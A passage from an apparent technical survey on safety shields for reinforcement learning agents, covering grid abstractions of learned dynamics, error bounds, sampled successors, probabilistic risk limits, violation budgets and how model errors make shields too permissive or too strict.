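Other researchers try to learn the states themselves from raw data. Bizzaro and Serafini (2026), in *Discrete World Models via Regularization*, learn states made of true-or-false variables, mainly for search and planning. Hernandez Cano, Perroni-Scharf and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic World Models for Sequential Decision Making*, build finite-state machines from continuous, non-visual data and use them to train policies. Neither method was designed for shielding, and a model good enough for planning can still omit a rare accident. Könighofer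 (2026), in *Safe Autonomous Agents via Shielding*, lists learned discrete world models among the recent advances relevant to shields, but calls an accurate world model the central assumption of shielding.

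## Dividing continuous learned dynamics into cells

The merging algorithms work with observations from a short list, such as "edge" or "goal". Many systems instead produce measurements, such as a position in metres or a battery level, and the same value almost never occurs twice. To get a finite model, builders divide the range of each quantity into intervals. Each combination of intervals is a cell, which becomes one state of the model. For a robot with a position and a speed, 20 intervals for each give 400 cells.

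### Which cells can follow which

A cell contains infinitely many real states, and the same action can take them to different places. The shield is sound only if a cell's successors include every cell that any point in it can reach. With learned dynamics, the successors must therefore include every cell within the model's largest possible error of a predicted state. A cell counts as safe only if all its points are safe. Under these conditions, solving the finite game yields a shield that is also safe for the real states, because the finite model contains a counterpart to every real movement.

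A cart moves along a track where harm begins at x = 1. The action "stay" is always safe. The action "step" moves the cart forward by 0.15 with an error of up to 0.05, so it advances by 0.10 to 0.20. Stepping is therefore safe from any position below 0.8.

Suppose the cells are 0.1 wide and each includes its lower border but not its upper one. A step from the cell between 0.7 and 0.8 always ends below 1.0, but a step from the cell between 0.8 and 0.9 can end as far along as 1.1. The shield therefore allows stepping in the first cell and blocks it in the second, which correctly puts the limit at 0.8.

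Cells of width 0.3, counted from zero, give a worse result. From the cell between 0.6 and 0.9, a step can end beyond 1.0, so the shield blocks stepping at 0.6 and above. A cart at 0.65 would get no further than 0.85, but the shield must treat it like one at 0.89. Shifting the coarse cells to put a border at x = 1 would raise the limit to 0.7 without adding cells.

Now suppose the true error can reach 0.12. A step can then move the cart by up to 0.27, so stepping is safe only from positions below 0.73.

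| Cell width | Shield allows stepping | If the error is at most 0.05 | If the error can reach 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | below 0.8 | Correct limit | Unsafe permissions from 0.73 to 0.8 |
| 0.3 | below 0.6 | Over-blocking from 0.6 to 0.8 | Over-blocking from 0.6 to 0.73 |

The fine grid permits a step from 0.78, which can take the cart to 1.05. The coarse grid avoids this only because its excess safety margin happens to be larger than the model's undetected error. Smaller cells make the shield follow the model more closely, which helps only if the model's error bound is correct.

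### A shield for unknown dynamics

Reed and Lahijanian (2024) built a complete shield this way in *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics*. They assume that the next state is an unknown function of the current state and action, plus random noise within a known limit. The agent has a finite set of actions. The data are independent samples of a state, an action and the state that followed.

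The function is learned with deep kernel learning, a variant of Gaussian process regression. Gaussian process regression predicts the outcome at a new point from the recorded outcomes at similar points. It also returns a standard deviation, which is larger where the data are sparse. A function called the kernel measures similarity. Common kernels treat two points as similar only if they lie close together, so systems with many variables need a lot of data, and computing time grows with the cube of the number of data points. Deep kernel learning passes both points through a neural network before comparing them. The network trains on all the data, while the prediction uses a small subset.

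*Promises of Deep Kernel Learning for Control Synthesis* (Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2023) compares deep kernels with ordinary ones on simulated vehicles. For a car described by five quantities, the largest prediction error over 100,000 test points was 0.75 with an ordinary kernel and 0.13 with the best deep kernel.

The shield also needs a limit on the prediction error. It comes from Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2024), in *Error Bounds For Gaussian Process Regression Under Bounded Support Noise*. With probability at least 1 − δ, the prediction at a point x is off by no more than

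ε(x) = σ(x) · √(B² − c) + √(½ λ(x) · ln(2/δ)).

The first term accounts for gaps in the data. It grows with the standard deviation σ(x) and with B, an upper limit on how complicated the unknown function is relative to the kernel. The number c, which comes from the data, tightens the bound. The second term accounts for noise in the recorded outcomes, and λ(x) shrinks towards zero as data accumulate.

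This theorem bounds the error at each point separately, but the shield needs a bound that holds at all points in a cell at once. Reed and Lahijanian use the largest ε(x) in the cell, which does not by itself guarantee that. A second theorem by Reed and colleagues would provide the guarantee. Its bound holds everywhere with certainty, given B and the noise limit, but it is wider because it assumes the worst possible noise in every sample.

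### From error bounds to allowed actions

The finite model is an interval MDP, in which each transition probability is known only to lie between two bounds. For each cell and action, a program calculates a region that contains the model's predictions for every point in the cell, then allows for ε and the noise. If this region fits inside one neighbouring cell, the lower bound for moving there is high. If it only partly overlaps a cell, the lower bound is zero but the upper bound is not. Cell borders follow the edges of obstacles and other marked areas, so no cell lies partly inside one. Everything outside the modelled range becomes one extra state, which counts as unsafe in the experiments.

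Reed and Lahijanian combine this model with an automaton for the safety rule. For each state, their algorithm computes the highest probability of a violation that any allowed actions and any probabilities within the intervals could produce. It deletes actions whose probability reaches the threshold p, then repeats the calculation until there are none left to delete. Because the calculation covers the worst behaviour that the shield still permits, p limits the risk of the whole run. The tempestpy library instead computes the risk of an action as if the agent behaves as safely as possible afterwards. Reed and Lahijanian prove that if the worst-case probability from a cell is below p in the finite model, it is also below p in the real system.

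Reed and Lahijanian describe their shield as the first to offer guarantees of unlimited duration for unknown systems with continuous states. *Learning-based Symbolic Abstractions for Nonlinear Control Systems* (Hashimoto, Saoud and colleagues, 2020) had already combined Gaussian processes, an error bound and a safety game to keep a system inside a safe region forever, even while it was collecting its data. But unlike Reed and Lahijanian's method, it requires part of the dynamics to be known in advance.

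### Tests in two and six dimensions

All of Reed and Lahijanian's tests used p = 0.05. The first system moved in a square, with 1,000 recorded samples for each mode of motion. Building the finite model took about 16 minutes, and computing each shield took under a second. In the most complicated of three environments, the agent travelled between a reward zone in a wet area and a charging station. A wet agent had to visit a drying area or wait three steps before charging, and avoid obstacles throughout. Reed and Lahijanian simulated 1,000 steps from a million random starting points and found no violations in any environment. The agent could still reach the reward zone and the charger repeatedly.

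The second system was an Earth-observing satellite in Basilisk, a flight-approved spacecraft simulator. The satellite had 35 actions, including pointing at the sun, sending data to the ground and taking images. The model tracked six quantities: battery power, the speed of the reaction wheels that turn the satellite, three rotation rates and the pointing error relative to the sun. It used 125,000 samples for each mode. The resulting 51,450 cells took 17 hours to compute, and the shield took under five minutes more.

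Here the rule required only that the satellite stay safe for the next two one-minute steps. The shield could guarantee this in 59.6% of the cells, and in another 20.4% no action could guarantee it. Reed and Lahijanian then simulated 1,000 satellites that chose random actions for ten orbits. All the shielded satellites survived, while the unshielded ones all failed well before the end, usually because they ran out of power.

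Ten low orbits take roughly 15 hours, while the guarantee covers two minutes at a time. The guarantee does not rule out the satellite entering a cell where no action works, so its long survival is an experimental result, not a proven one. When Reed and Lahijanian required safety for all time, the algorithm found no safe action at all. They suspect that the model lacked necessary information, such as the direction the wheels spin. Coarse cells may also have contributed, since 51,450 cells for six quantities allow only about six intervals per quantity. Halving the width of every interval would multiply the number of cells by 64. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) meets the same limit with learned linear models and restricts its guarantees to discrete or low-dimensional states.

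One way to use fewer cells is to repeatedly split only those with the most uncertain results, as Reed and colleagues did in 2023. For a car with three state variables, two rounds of splitting reduced the undecided share of the state space from 43% to 13%, with about a tenth of the cells that a uniformly fine grid would have needed.

### The assumption behind the error bound

The guarantee depends on B, the limit on the unknown function's complexity. If B is too small, so is the error bound, and the shield makes the same mistake as the fine grid that let the cart step from 0.78. If B is far too large, each cell has so many successors that the shield blocks almost everything.

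Researchers disagree about whether anyone can choose B reliably. Reed and colleagues point to an existing technique for bounding it formally. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) argues that engineers currently cannot derive B from the knowledge they usually have. That paper concerns programs that tune a system by trying only settings they predict to be safe, but these programs rely on the same assumption. In experiments with such programs, *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) found that an invalid B easily led to safety violations, and it warns that a very cautious B can leave the program stuck. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) instead estimates B from data and proves safety for the resulting tuning algorithm.

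Deep kernels make B harder to choose, because B depends on the kernel, which now depends on a trained network. A poorly trained network can also make the model overconfident. In one mode of a two-dimensional system, Reed and colleagues found that the true value was within two standard deviations of the prediction only 21% of the time, when about 95% would be expected. Adding a layer to the network or changing its training fixed this. Test data can reveal such errors, but only in the regions they cover.

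*Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (Nazeri, Badings and colleagues, 2025) builds an interval MDP directly from noisy samples, without B. It instead requires a Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the next state can change when the current state or action changes slightly. This constant has a more direct physical meaning than B, but a builder still has to obtain a valid value for it to get the finite model's PAC guarantee.

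### Estimating successors by sampling

Computing every reachable cell can be very slow or even impossible, especially for hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with sudden jumps. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) therefore estimates the reachable cells by placing evenly spaced points in each cell, simulating an action from each point and recording the cells where the simulations end. The simulator is handmade. A learned one could replace it but would add its own error.

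Simulating from only some points in a cell gives up the hard guarantee. Suppose a builder tests the cart's cell between 0.8 and 0.9 with one step from 0.80 and one from 0.85, and the cart happens to advance by 0.12 each time. Both simulations end below 1.0, so the shield allows stepping throughout the cell, although a step from 0.89 can reach 1.09. Missing a successor can never make the shield stricter, so errors of this kind can only make it allow unsafe actions. Brorholt and colleagues reduce the danger by simulating the worst random outcome where they know it, or by sampling the random outcomes systematically too.

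They compared sampling with JuliaReach, a program that computes a region guaranteed to contain every reachable state. In their example, a player has to keep a ball bouncing by hitting it, and the ball loses a random share of its speed with each bounce. To test the sampled shields, they had an agent act at random for a million episodes.

| Cell width | How successors were found | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
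| 0.02 | 2 sample points per dimension | 1 min 50 s | Unsafe run found |
| 0.02 | 4 sample points per dimension | 2 min 14 s | No violation found |
| 0.01 | 4 sample points per dimension | 19 min | No violation found |
| 0.01 | JuliaReach, time step 0.002 | 24 h 30 min | Starting state considered unsafe |
| 0.01 | JuliaReach, time step 0.001 | 41 h 5 min | Safe by construction |

A million episodes without a violation give 99% confidence that no more than about five in a million would fail. This is strong evidence for this agent in this simulator, but an agent that seeks out the transitions that sampling missed could fail more often. Brorholt and colleagues also report that sampling three points per dimension captured over 99% of randomly chosen transitions, though safety depends more on where the missed transitions lie than on that average.

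Sampling more points can also leave the system without a usable shield. For a voltage converter with cells of width 0.05, sampling two points per dimension produced a shield that passed the random test. With three or four points, the algorithm found more successors and classified the starting state as unsafe. Smaller cells solved the problem, which suggests that the extra successors came from the coarse grid and not from a real danger.

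*Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that automates the method. The tool draws random outcomes from the simulator instead of selecting the worst ones, so it can miss rare cases. Users can make this less likely by raising the number of repetitions. By default, the tool reports an error if a simulation leaves the grid, but users can instead declare everything outside the grid safe or unsafe. For the bouncing ball, treating the outside as unsafe produced a shield that forbids hitting a ball that is already too fast.

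Some methods fall between sampling and full computation: they sample successors and also estimate how reliable those successors are. *Symbolic Abstractions From Data* (2021) builds a finite model from data with a PAC guarantee. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) notes that the model from one such approach may still be wrong on a small part of the state space, which more computation can shrink. A shield builder would also need to know whether the agent is likely to enter that part.

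### Coordinates that fit the motion

Rectangular cells often fit a system badly. For example, an object that circles an obstacle at a constant distance never hits it, but a cell in x and y coordinates contains points at several distances, some of which lead into cells that overlap the obstacle. The algorithm marks that cell as unsafe, then the cells that lead to it, and on a coarse grid it can mark every cell as unsafe. Using the angle and the distance from the centre as coordinates avoids this problem because the distance never changes.

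In *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation*, Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2024) reduce the number of cells by defining the grid in transformed coordinates. To find a cell's successors, they convert the cell back to the original coordinates, apply the dynamics and convert the result to the transformed coordinates. They prove that the change of coordinates preserves safety if the computed set includes every successor. Their experiments found successors by sampling, which can miss some, so the shields they tested lack that guarantee.

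| System | New coordinates | Cells before | Cells after | Time before | Time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite avoiding obstacles | Angle and distance from the centre | 176,400 | 27,300 | 2 min 41 s | 10 s |
| Bouncing ball | Mechanical energy and velocity | 520,000 | 650 | 19 min | 1.3 s |
| Pole balanced on a cart | Angle and adjusted rotation speed | 900 | 400 | 0.5 s | 0.2 s |

The ball benefits most because its energy stays constant between bounces. Pairing energy with height instead of velocity made the algorithm mark every cell unsafe, because energy and height do not show whether the ball is rising or falling. The comparison is somewhat informal, since Brorholt and colleagues chose grid sizes for which the shields looked similar, and neither shield in a pair allowed everything that the other did.

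The smaller models did not make the agents perform worse. In the satellite task, where the agent earned rewards by reaching targets, the average return was 1.50 with the new shield, 0.79 with the original one and 1.12 without a shield.

Brorholt and colleagues knew from physics which quantity stays constant for the satellite and the ball, but they knew of no useful constant for the pole. The pole is therefore closer to the situation of a builder with learned dynamics, who may not know of one either. They computed a rough shield with only three steps of lookahead, fitted a curve to the border between allowed and forbidden actions, and measured rotation speed relative to that curve. This worked without special knowledge of the system but produced the smallest saving of the three.

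## Shields that allow a limited probability of harm

Even if a grid fits the motion well, an absolute ban on harm works only if the agent always has a risk-free action. Suppose the floor of the delivery robot's building is slightly slippery, so that every action in every state has at least a 0.1% chance of ending in Fallen. The algorithm for the winning region ignores how small this chance is, so it deletes Start, Ledge and Goal in the first round and leaves no shield. If only the detour is slippery, the shield lets the robot walk to the Ledge and back forever but never lets it deliver a parcel.

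Real machines often carry a small risk of serious harm. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of sensors and actuators, which rarely fail but can cause a catastrophe when they do. A model that leaves out these failures is too optimistic, but a shield built to guard against a failure at every step blocks too many actions. A shield can instead allow some probability of harm, up to a set limit.

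A limit on the probability of harm needs a time span. If the probability is 0.1% at each step, the chance of harm within 1,000 steps is about 63%, and over unlimited time harm is certain. Designers therefore often set a horizon of h steps, such as the length of a mission or the life of a battery, although a short horizon can leave out dangers that arise later.

### Limits for each decision

The simplest such shield evaluates each decision separately, as in the tempestpy library. It allows an action if the action's risk over the next h steps is at most a threshold ε, assuming the agent behaves as safely as possible afterwards. On the original, dry floor, crossing the ledge has a risk of 2%, because the robot can take the detour on all later deliveries. A shield with ε = 5% allows the crossing, and one with ε = 1% blocks it. If no action qualifies, the shield can either allow the safest action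 or use a fixed response, such as landing a drone.

A fixed threshold is of little help in a state where every action is dangerous. Jansen and colleagues therefore compare each action with the safest one available. Their relative shield allows action a in state s if

δ · risk(s, a) ≤ lowest risk in s,

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. With δ = 1 only the safest actions pass, with δ = 0 every action does, and with δ = 0.5 the agent may take up to twice the lowest risk. The safest action always passes, so the agent is never left without a choice, and the shield never raises the lowest risk that the agent can achieve. The shield stores the risks in a table, so an operator can change δ while the agent is running.

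Comparing risks by their ratio causes problems when the lowest risk is high or zero. With δ = 0.5, the shield allows a risk of 2% where the safest action carries 1%, but also a risk of 80% where the safest action carries 40%. At the Ledge, the lowest risk is zero because the robot can go back, so the shield blocks crossing for every δ above zero. Tappler and colleagues' 95% rule avoids this second problem because it compares probabilities of staying safe. Crossing keeps the robot safe with a probability of 98%, which is more than 95% of the 100% for going back. Another solution is an additive version of the relative shield, which allows any action whose risk exceeds the lowest by no more than a fixed amount.

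To model the other agents, Jansen and colleagues observe them in small training maps and count how often each one takes each path. They keep separate counts for each rough position of the protected agent, such as near or far, north or south, and convert the counts to probabilities in the model. Using these broad zones reduces the data needed and allows the same behaviour model to be reused on new maps, provided the exact position makes little difference. In the Pac-Man and warehouse tests, shielded agents committed fewer violations and needed orders of magnitude fewer episodes to learn.

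### Small risks add up

A limit on each decision does not limit the risk of a whole run. With ε = 5%, the shield allows the robot to cross on every delivery, because each crossing carries only a 2% risk of a fall. The total probability of a fall is already 5.9% after three crossings, and it reaches 64% after 50. Each time, the shield correctly calculates that the risk stays below 5% if the robot crosses now and is careful from then on, but it does not force the robot to be careful later.

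Lowering the threshold doesn't solve this. If the owner accepts a total risk of 5%, the robot could cross twice, at a total risk of 3.96%. But a per-decision shield forbids every crossing if ε is below 2% and allows unlimited crossings otherwise. To stop the robot after two crossings, the shield has to keep a record of the robot's past actions.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges the problem but still favours judging each decision separately, because shields with a memory tend to be conservative and hard to compute, and because they block actions on account of earlier risks even if those risks led to no harm. Whether this second objection is convincing depends on the purpose of the limit. If an owner has promised an insurer that the robot will fall with a probability of at most 5% this year, the risk of every crossing counts towards that limit, including crossings that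 turn out well. If the owner only wants to know whether the next crossing is worth its risk, past crossings are irrelevant.

### Why no shield can offer both guarantees

When no risk is allowed, a single shield can make every policy safe and leave every already safe policy unchanged. Heck and colleagues use a five-state counterexample to prove that this is not always possible when the limit on the total probability of harm is between 0 and 100%.

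In the robot example, a lift takes the robot to a left or a right ledge with equal probability. At either ledge the robot can wait, which is safe, or jump, which always leads to the Fallen state. The total probability of reaching Fallen may be at most 50%.

| Policy | Probability of a fall | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Never jump | 0% | Yes |
| Jump only at the left ledge | 50% | Yes |
| Jump only at the right ledge | 50% | Yes |
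| Jump at both ledges | 100% | No |

A shield that enforces the limit has to stop the last policy at one of the ledges. If it blocks the jump on the left, it also blocks a robot that follows the second policy, because that robot arrives at the left ledge with the same history and proposes the same action. Yet the second policy is within the limit. If the shield blocks the jump on the right instead, it interferes with the third policy. Heck and colleagues extend the proof to every limit strictly between 0 and 100% by changing the probabilities of the first step.

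Total risk is hard to limit because it depends on what the agent would do in all possible runs, while the shield observes only one. If the robot reaches the left ledge, the shield can't determine what it would have done at the right one. This doesn't matter when the limit is zero, because a jump at either ledge is enough to exceed it.

### Optimistic and pessimistic shields

A shield can deal with the unobserved runs by making an assumption about them. Heck and colleagues' optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible everywhere else. At each step it adds to a running total:

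probability of the run so far × (risk of the agent's choice − lowest risk in that state).

The shield lets the agent choose any action until the next choice would push this total above the limit minus the lowest risk achievable from the start. From then on, it allows only the safest actions. With a limit of 5%, the robot's first crossing adds 0.02 and the second adds 0.98 × 0.02, for a total of 0.0396. A third would raise the total to 0.0588, so the shield blocks that crossing.

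This enforces the total limit for a robot that crosses on every delivery, but not in the example with the lift. There, a jump on either side adds 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which is just within the limit. The shield therefore allows both jumps, and a robot that jumps at both ledges always falls. The optimistic shield never interferes with a safe policy, but it guarantees only that, for each run, some safe policy could have made the same choices.

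The pessimistic shield assumes the worst about the unobserved runs. It adds up how much safer the agent has been than the most reckless possible agent, and allows risky actions only once this sum is large enough. The total limit then holds for every agent, but the shield may interfere with any policy whose choices so far are consistent with an unsafe one. In the lift example, it blocks both jumps. In the original delivery task, a reckless robot that keeps crossing is certain to fall eventually, and it could still start crossing repeatedly after any number of detours. Detours therefore add nothing to the sum, and the shield never allows a crossing.

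### Building a safe shield from a log

Saturated shields, as Heck and colleagues call them, lie between these extremes. They enforce the limit but would break it if they allowed even one more policy. In the lift example, one saturated shield allows the jump on the left and blocks it on the right, and another does the reverse. Others divide the risk, for example by letting the robot jump with a probability of up to 30% on the left and up to 70% on the right. No saturated shield is best for every agent, because each allows a different set of safe policies.

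Heck and colleagues prove that every MDP has a saturated shield but give no algorithm that computes one directly. Instead they approach one step by step, using a log of what the agent has tried to do:

1. Start with a shield that allows only the safest actions.
2. Take the next entry from the log, which consists of a history and the agent's choice at that point.
3. Calculate the highest total risk that any agent could cause if the shield allowed this choice as well.
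4. Add the choice if this risk is within the limit, and skip it otherwise.

Every shield in this sequence is safe, but the order of the log affects which actions are allowed. If a jump on the left comes first, the shield allows it and later rejects the jump on the right. Early actions of little use to the agent can use up the allowed risk and leave too little for a more valuable action.

The log can also grow while the agent is working. This online version blocks a new risky choice the first time the agent proposes it, and decides whether to add it only after the episode ends. Updating the shield immediately would break the guarantee, because a robot that jumps at both ledges would be allowed to jump at whichever ledge the lift had taken it to, so it would fall every time.

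If the agent picks its actions at random, these shields need the probability of each action as well as the action chosen, because a 10% chance of jumping uses less of the allowed probability of harm than jumping for certain.

### How the shields compared in tests

Heck and colleagues tested the shields on four models: a small corridor with a pit, a battery-powered device that serves requests, and two drone delivery tasks. In each model, they tested the shields with a greedy agent that ignored safety, a timid agent trained to prefer safe choices, and an agent that acted at random. The table gives results for the greedy agent in the drone tasks, where the limit on total risk was 20%.

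| Shield | Small map: risk | Small map: actions allowed | Large map: risk | Large map: actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 100% | 91.2% | 100% |
| Safest actions only | 0% | 20.7% | 0% | 16.0% |
| Relative, additive | 24.0% | 100% | 13.9% | 91.5% |
| Optimistic | 24.2% | 100% | 58.6% | 96.7% |
| Pessimistic | 0% | 20.7% | 0% | 16.0% |
| Built from a log | 20.0% | 65.6% | 20.0% | 74.3% |
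| Built online | 16.0% | 53.8% | 19.7% | 73.3% |
| Built from a log, without memory | 5.4% | 23.9% | 0% | 16.0% |

The optimistic shield exceeded the limit on both maps, and the pessimistic shield was no more useful than banning all avoidable risk. The two shields that remember the agent's history, one built from a log and one built online, allowed 2.6 to 4.6 times as many actions as the pessimistic one and still met the limit. The shield built online performed almost as well as the one built from a log.

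The additive relative shield had no effect on the small map, but on the large one it met the limit and allowed more actions than any guaranteed shield. Its success depended on the model and the setting. In many tests it either allowed everything or blocked as much as a zero-risk shield, and Heck and colleagues describe its parameter as hard to tune. The original version with the ratio blocked every avoidable risk in all the tests, as it does at the Ledge. However, these tests do not show it at its best, because Jansen and colleagues designed it for situations where every action is risky, and all four models had a risk-free policy.

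The shield in the last row of the table ignores the history and decides by the current state alone. It was often much stricter, since it must allow a risky action on every visit to a state or on none. But it learns faster, because everything the agent does in a state counts towards the same entry. With the random agent on the small map, it allowed 81.2% of actions, while the shield with a full memory allowed 72.2%, no better than the zero-risk shield. A random agent rarely repeats a long history, so most of the full-memory shield's entries probably never apply again.

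Each shield built in advance used a log of a million of the agent's steps, though in most cases the share of allowed actions was close to its maximum after 40,000. A simulator can easily supply a million steps, but a physical robot might need weeks.

### Violation budgets

Another way to enforce a total limit is to give the agent a violation budget and let it decide how to spend it. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, attach the budget to the state as an extra number. At the start it equals the total limit. At every step the agent chooses an action and also states a budget for each possible next state. The shield enforces two rules:

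- The average of the next budgets, weighted by the probabilities of the next states, must not exceed the current budget.
- No next budget may be lower than the lowest risk achievable from that state.

For an unsafe state the lowest risk is 1, so a chance of reaching one uses up budget. Suppose the robot has a total budget of 0.05 and wants to cross. Fallen has a probability of 0.02 and needs a budget of 1. The budget b that remains after a successful crossing therefore satisfies

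0.05 = 0.02 · 1 + 0.98 · b,

which gives b = 0.0306. After a second crossing, the same calculation leaves 0.0108. That is too little for a third, which costs 0.02, but the robot may cross with a probability of 0.0108 / 0.02, or about 0.54, and go back otherwise. After that its budget is zero and it has to take the detour on every later delivery. The total probability of a fall is

0.02 + 0.98 · 0.02 + 0.98² · 0.54 · 0.02 ≈ 0.05.

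The detour adds no risk of harm, so the robot can spread its crossings over any number of deliveries. A trained agent would cross only on the deliveries where speed earns the most reward.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy that follows the two rules stays within the total limit and that, if the shield knows the lowest risks exactly, the best policy under the rules gets as much reward as the best safe policy. This is consistent with Heck and colleagues' proof that a similar combination is impossible, because the agent's task is different. Before the lift moves, the robot has to state its budgets for both ledges. If it states 1 for the left and 0 for the right, it commits to not jumping on the right, which is the information that an ordinary shield lacks. The drawback is that the agent has to learn to set budgets. A finished agent that only proposes actions can use this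 shield only if another component sets its budgets.

The shield must not underestimate the lowest risk achievable from a state, or it may let the agent enter that state with too small a risk budget for any available action. Value iteration, the usual way to calculate these risks, starts with a risk of zero for every safe state and repeatedly updates each state's risk from those of its successors, so stopping early gives values that are too low. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore use interval iteration, a variant that also gives upper bounds, and build the shield from those bounds. Tighter bounds bring the achievable reward closer to the best possible, provided that some policy has a risk strictly below the limit.

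They tested the method with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. The six environments had between 81 and more than 100,000 states relevant to safety, and the limits on total risk ranged from 0.1% to 5%. The shielded agent stayed within the limit in every environment, both during and after training. In the four tasks where the agent had to reach a goal on a grid, it earned the maximum reward or close to it.

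The shielded agent usually learned slightly more slowly than unshielded PPO, but it took much longer on two grids with a field of lava. The fastest route on those grids led straight across the lava, and unshielded PPO found it at once. The shielded agent had to discover a bridge in one grid and a way around the lava in the other. Even so, it never needed more than 100,000 steps.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also compared the shielded agent with PPO-Lagrangian and CPO, two algorithms that learn to respect a limit from experience. Both seemed to learn the limit, but neither achieved a good reward in every environment. With the limit relaxed to 50%, CPO found the best policy in two of the simpler tasks, though much more slowly than the shielded agent, while PPO-Lagrangian still failed in both. The comparison favours the shield because it received the exact transition probabilities relevant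 to safety before training, while the other two algorithms had to discover the dangers during training.

### What the shields cost to compute and store

All these shields start by calculating the lowest achievable risk in each state. For a fixed horizon, the time this takes grows linearly with the number of states, the number of actions and the length of the horizon. Heck and colleagues needed less than a second for each of their models, the largest of which had about 87,000 states.

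The differences arise later. A per-decision or relative shield only looks up a risk and compares it with a threshold. The optimistic and pessimistic shields also keep a running total, so they don't have to store the whole history. A shield built from a log stores all the choices it has accepted, and for each decision it solves a small optimisation problem to check whether the agent's choice is a mixture of accepted ones. Heck and colleagues measured the following costs on the small drone map, again with the greedy agent and a limit of 20%:

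| Shield | Decisions per second, including the simulator | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|
| Safest actions only | 2,700 | 1.7 MB |
| Relative, additive | 2,600 | 1.9 MB |
| Optimistic | 1,800 | 4.1 MB |
| Pessimistic | 2,300 | 1.6 MB |
| Built from a log | 1,600 | 229 MB |
| Built online | 700 | 432 MB |
| Built from a log, without memory | 1,200 | 194 MB |

Even the slowest of these makes a decision in less than two milliseconds, which is fast enough for a delivery robot. Long runs could be a problem for the online version. On the same map, its speed fell from 2,200 decisions per second with 10-step episodes to 300 with 200-step episodes.

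A violation budget adds only one number to the state, which takes little storage, but it makes training harder because the agent has to choose budgets as well as actions and so has more combinations to explore. Earlier methods with equally strict guarantees usually relied on linear programming, which becomes slow for large models. Value iteration scales better, and in the Pac-Man environment Hamel-De le Court and colleagues could also leave the coins out of the safety calculation because they affect only the reward.

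The guarantees of both the log-based and the budget shields depend on the transition probabilities being correct. If the real risk of crossing the ledge is 4% but the model's estimate is 2%, a robot that uses its whole budget of 5% has a nearly 10% chance of falling. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues suggest replacing the known probabilities with cautious estimates that improve as the agent learns, but they have not yet built such a shield.

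## How model errors become unsafe permissions or needless blocks

When the learned model underestimates a risk, the shield becomes too permissive. Other model errors make it too strict. Some can have either effect, depending partly on whether the shield's owner forbids all harm or accepts a limited risk.

| Error | Effect under an absolute ban | Effect with an accepted risk | Symptom |
|---|---|---|---|
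| Wrong probability | None, unless the estimate is wrongly zero | Either error | Outcomes are more or less frequent than the model predicts |
| Missing transition | Unsafe permissions | Usually unsafe permissions | An outcome occurs that the model rules out |
| Invented transition | Over-blocking | Usually over-blocking | A predicted outcome never occurs |
| Merged states | Usually over-blocking | Either error | Outcomes in one model state depend on how the agent got there |
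| Wrong safety label | Either error | Either error | Accidents happen in "safe" states, or "unsafe" states prove harmless |
| Short horizon | Unsafe permissions | Unsafe permissions | The shield runs out of acceptable actions after approving every earlier step |
| Changed environment | Either error | Either error | Predictions that used to be accurate get worse |

A wrong probability matters only if the shield uses a risk threshold or the estimate is wrongly zero. A builder can detect such errors by comparing predicted and observed frequencies. For example, if the model puts the risk of falling while crossing a ledge at 2%, four falls in 50 crossings suggest the estimate is too low, because four or more falls would have only about a 2% chance if it were right.

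A transition missing from the learned model is typically a rare accident that never occurred in the log, so the shield treats a dangerous action as harmless. The first sign of this error may be the accident itself. If a harmless outcome is missing instead, the model overestimates the probability of the remaining outcomes, and the estimated risk can be too high.

Invented transitions exist in the model but not in reality. Coarse cells are one source, as when the cart at 0.65 seemed able to pass the danger line in one step. An invented transition to a harmful state can make the shield block a safe action. If the shield uses a risk threshold, an invented transition to a safe state can make it permit an unsafe action, because the transition lowers the estimated probability of harm. The builder can notice that a predicted outcome never occurs only if the shield still lets the agent try the action.

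Merged states share one set of predictions, which can cause either error, as with the two ledges and the two ramps.

A wrong safety label can make a shield fail even if all its transitions are correct. If Fallen is labeled safe, the shield won't block crossing. If Goal is labeled unsafe, an absolute ban on reaching unsafe states blocks both crossing and the detour, so the robot never delivers a parcel.

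*Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) illustrates the danger of a short horizon with a robot that looks only two squares ahead. The robot avoids a nearby vat of acid but steps onto a conveyor belt that carries it into another vat.

When the environment changes, a good model can start to underestimate or overestimate risk. A wet floor makes crossing riskier than the model predicts, and a new handrail makes it safer. Comparing recent prediction errors with older ones reveals such a change sooner than averaging all the model's errors together.

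A shield may be over-blocking if it often finds no action that meets the threshold and falls back on the least risky ones. Brorholt and colleagues recorded how often this happened in five simulated environments. Before the first model update, after 1,000 training episodes, their cautious shields used the fallback most of the time. In four environments, most of these shields rarely used it after one or two updates. The fifth contained a randomly moving aircraft, whose behaviour took more data to learn. But a high fallback rate does not prove over-blocking, because the shield treats an action it has too little data on much like one known to be dangerous.

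### How small errors accumulate

Prediction error is usually measured by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities that two distributions assign to each outcome. If the model predicts a 1% risk of falling while crossing and the true risk is 2%, the probabilities of Goal and Fallen are each off by 0.01, so the distance is ½ · (0.01 + 0.01) = 0.01.

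Suppose this distance is at most α for every action in every state. To see what follows for a run of n steps, imagine the real robot and a simulated copy that start in the same state and follow the same policy:

1. If two distributions are at most α apart, one can draw an outcome from each in such a way that the two outcomes match with a probability of at least 1 − α.
2. The robot and its copy are therefore still in the same state after one step with a probability of at least 1 − α, and they stay together for all n steps with a probability of at least (1 − α)ⁿ.
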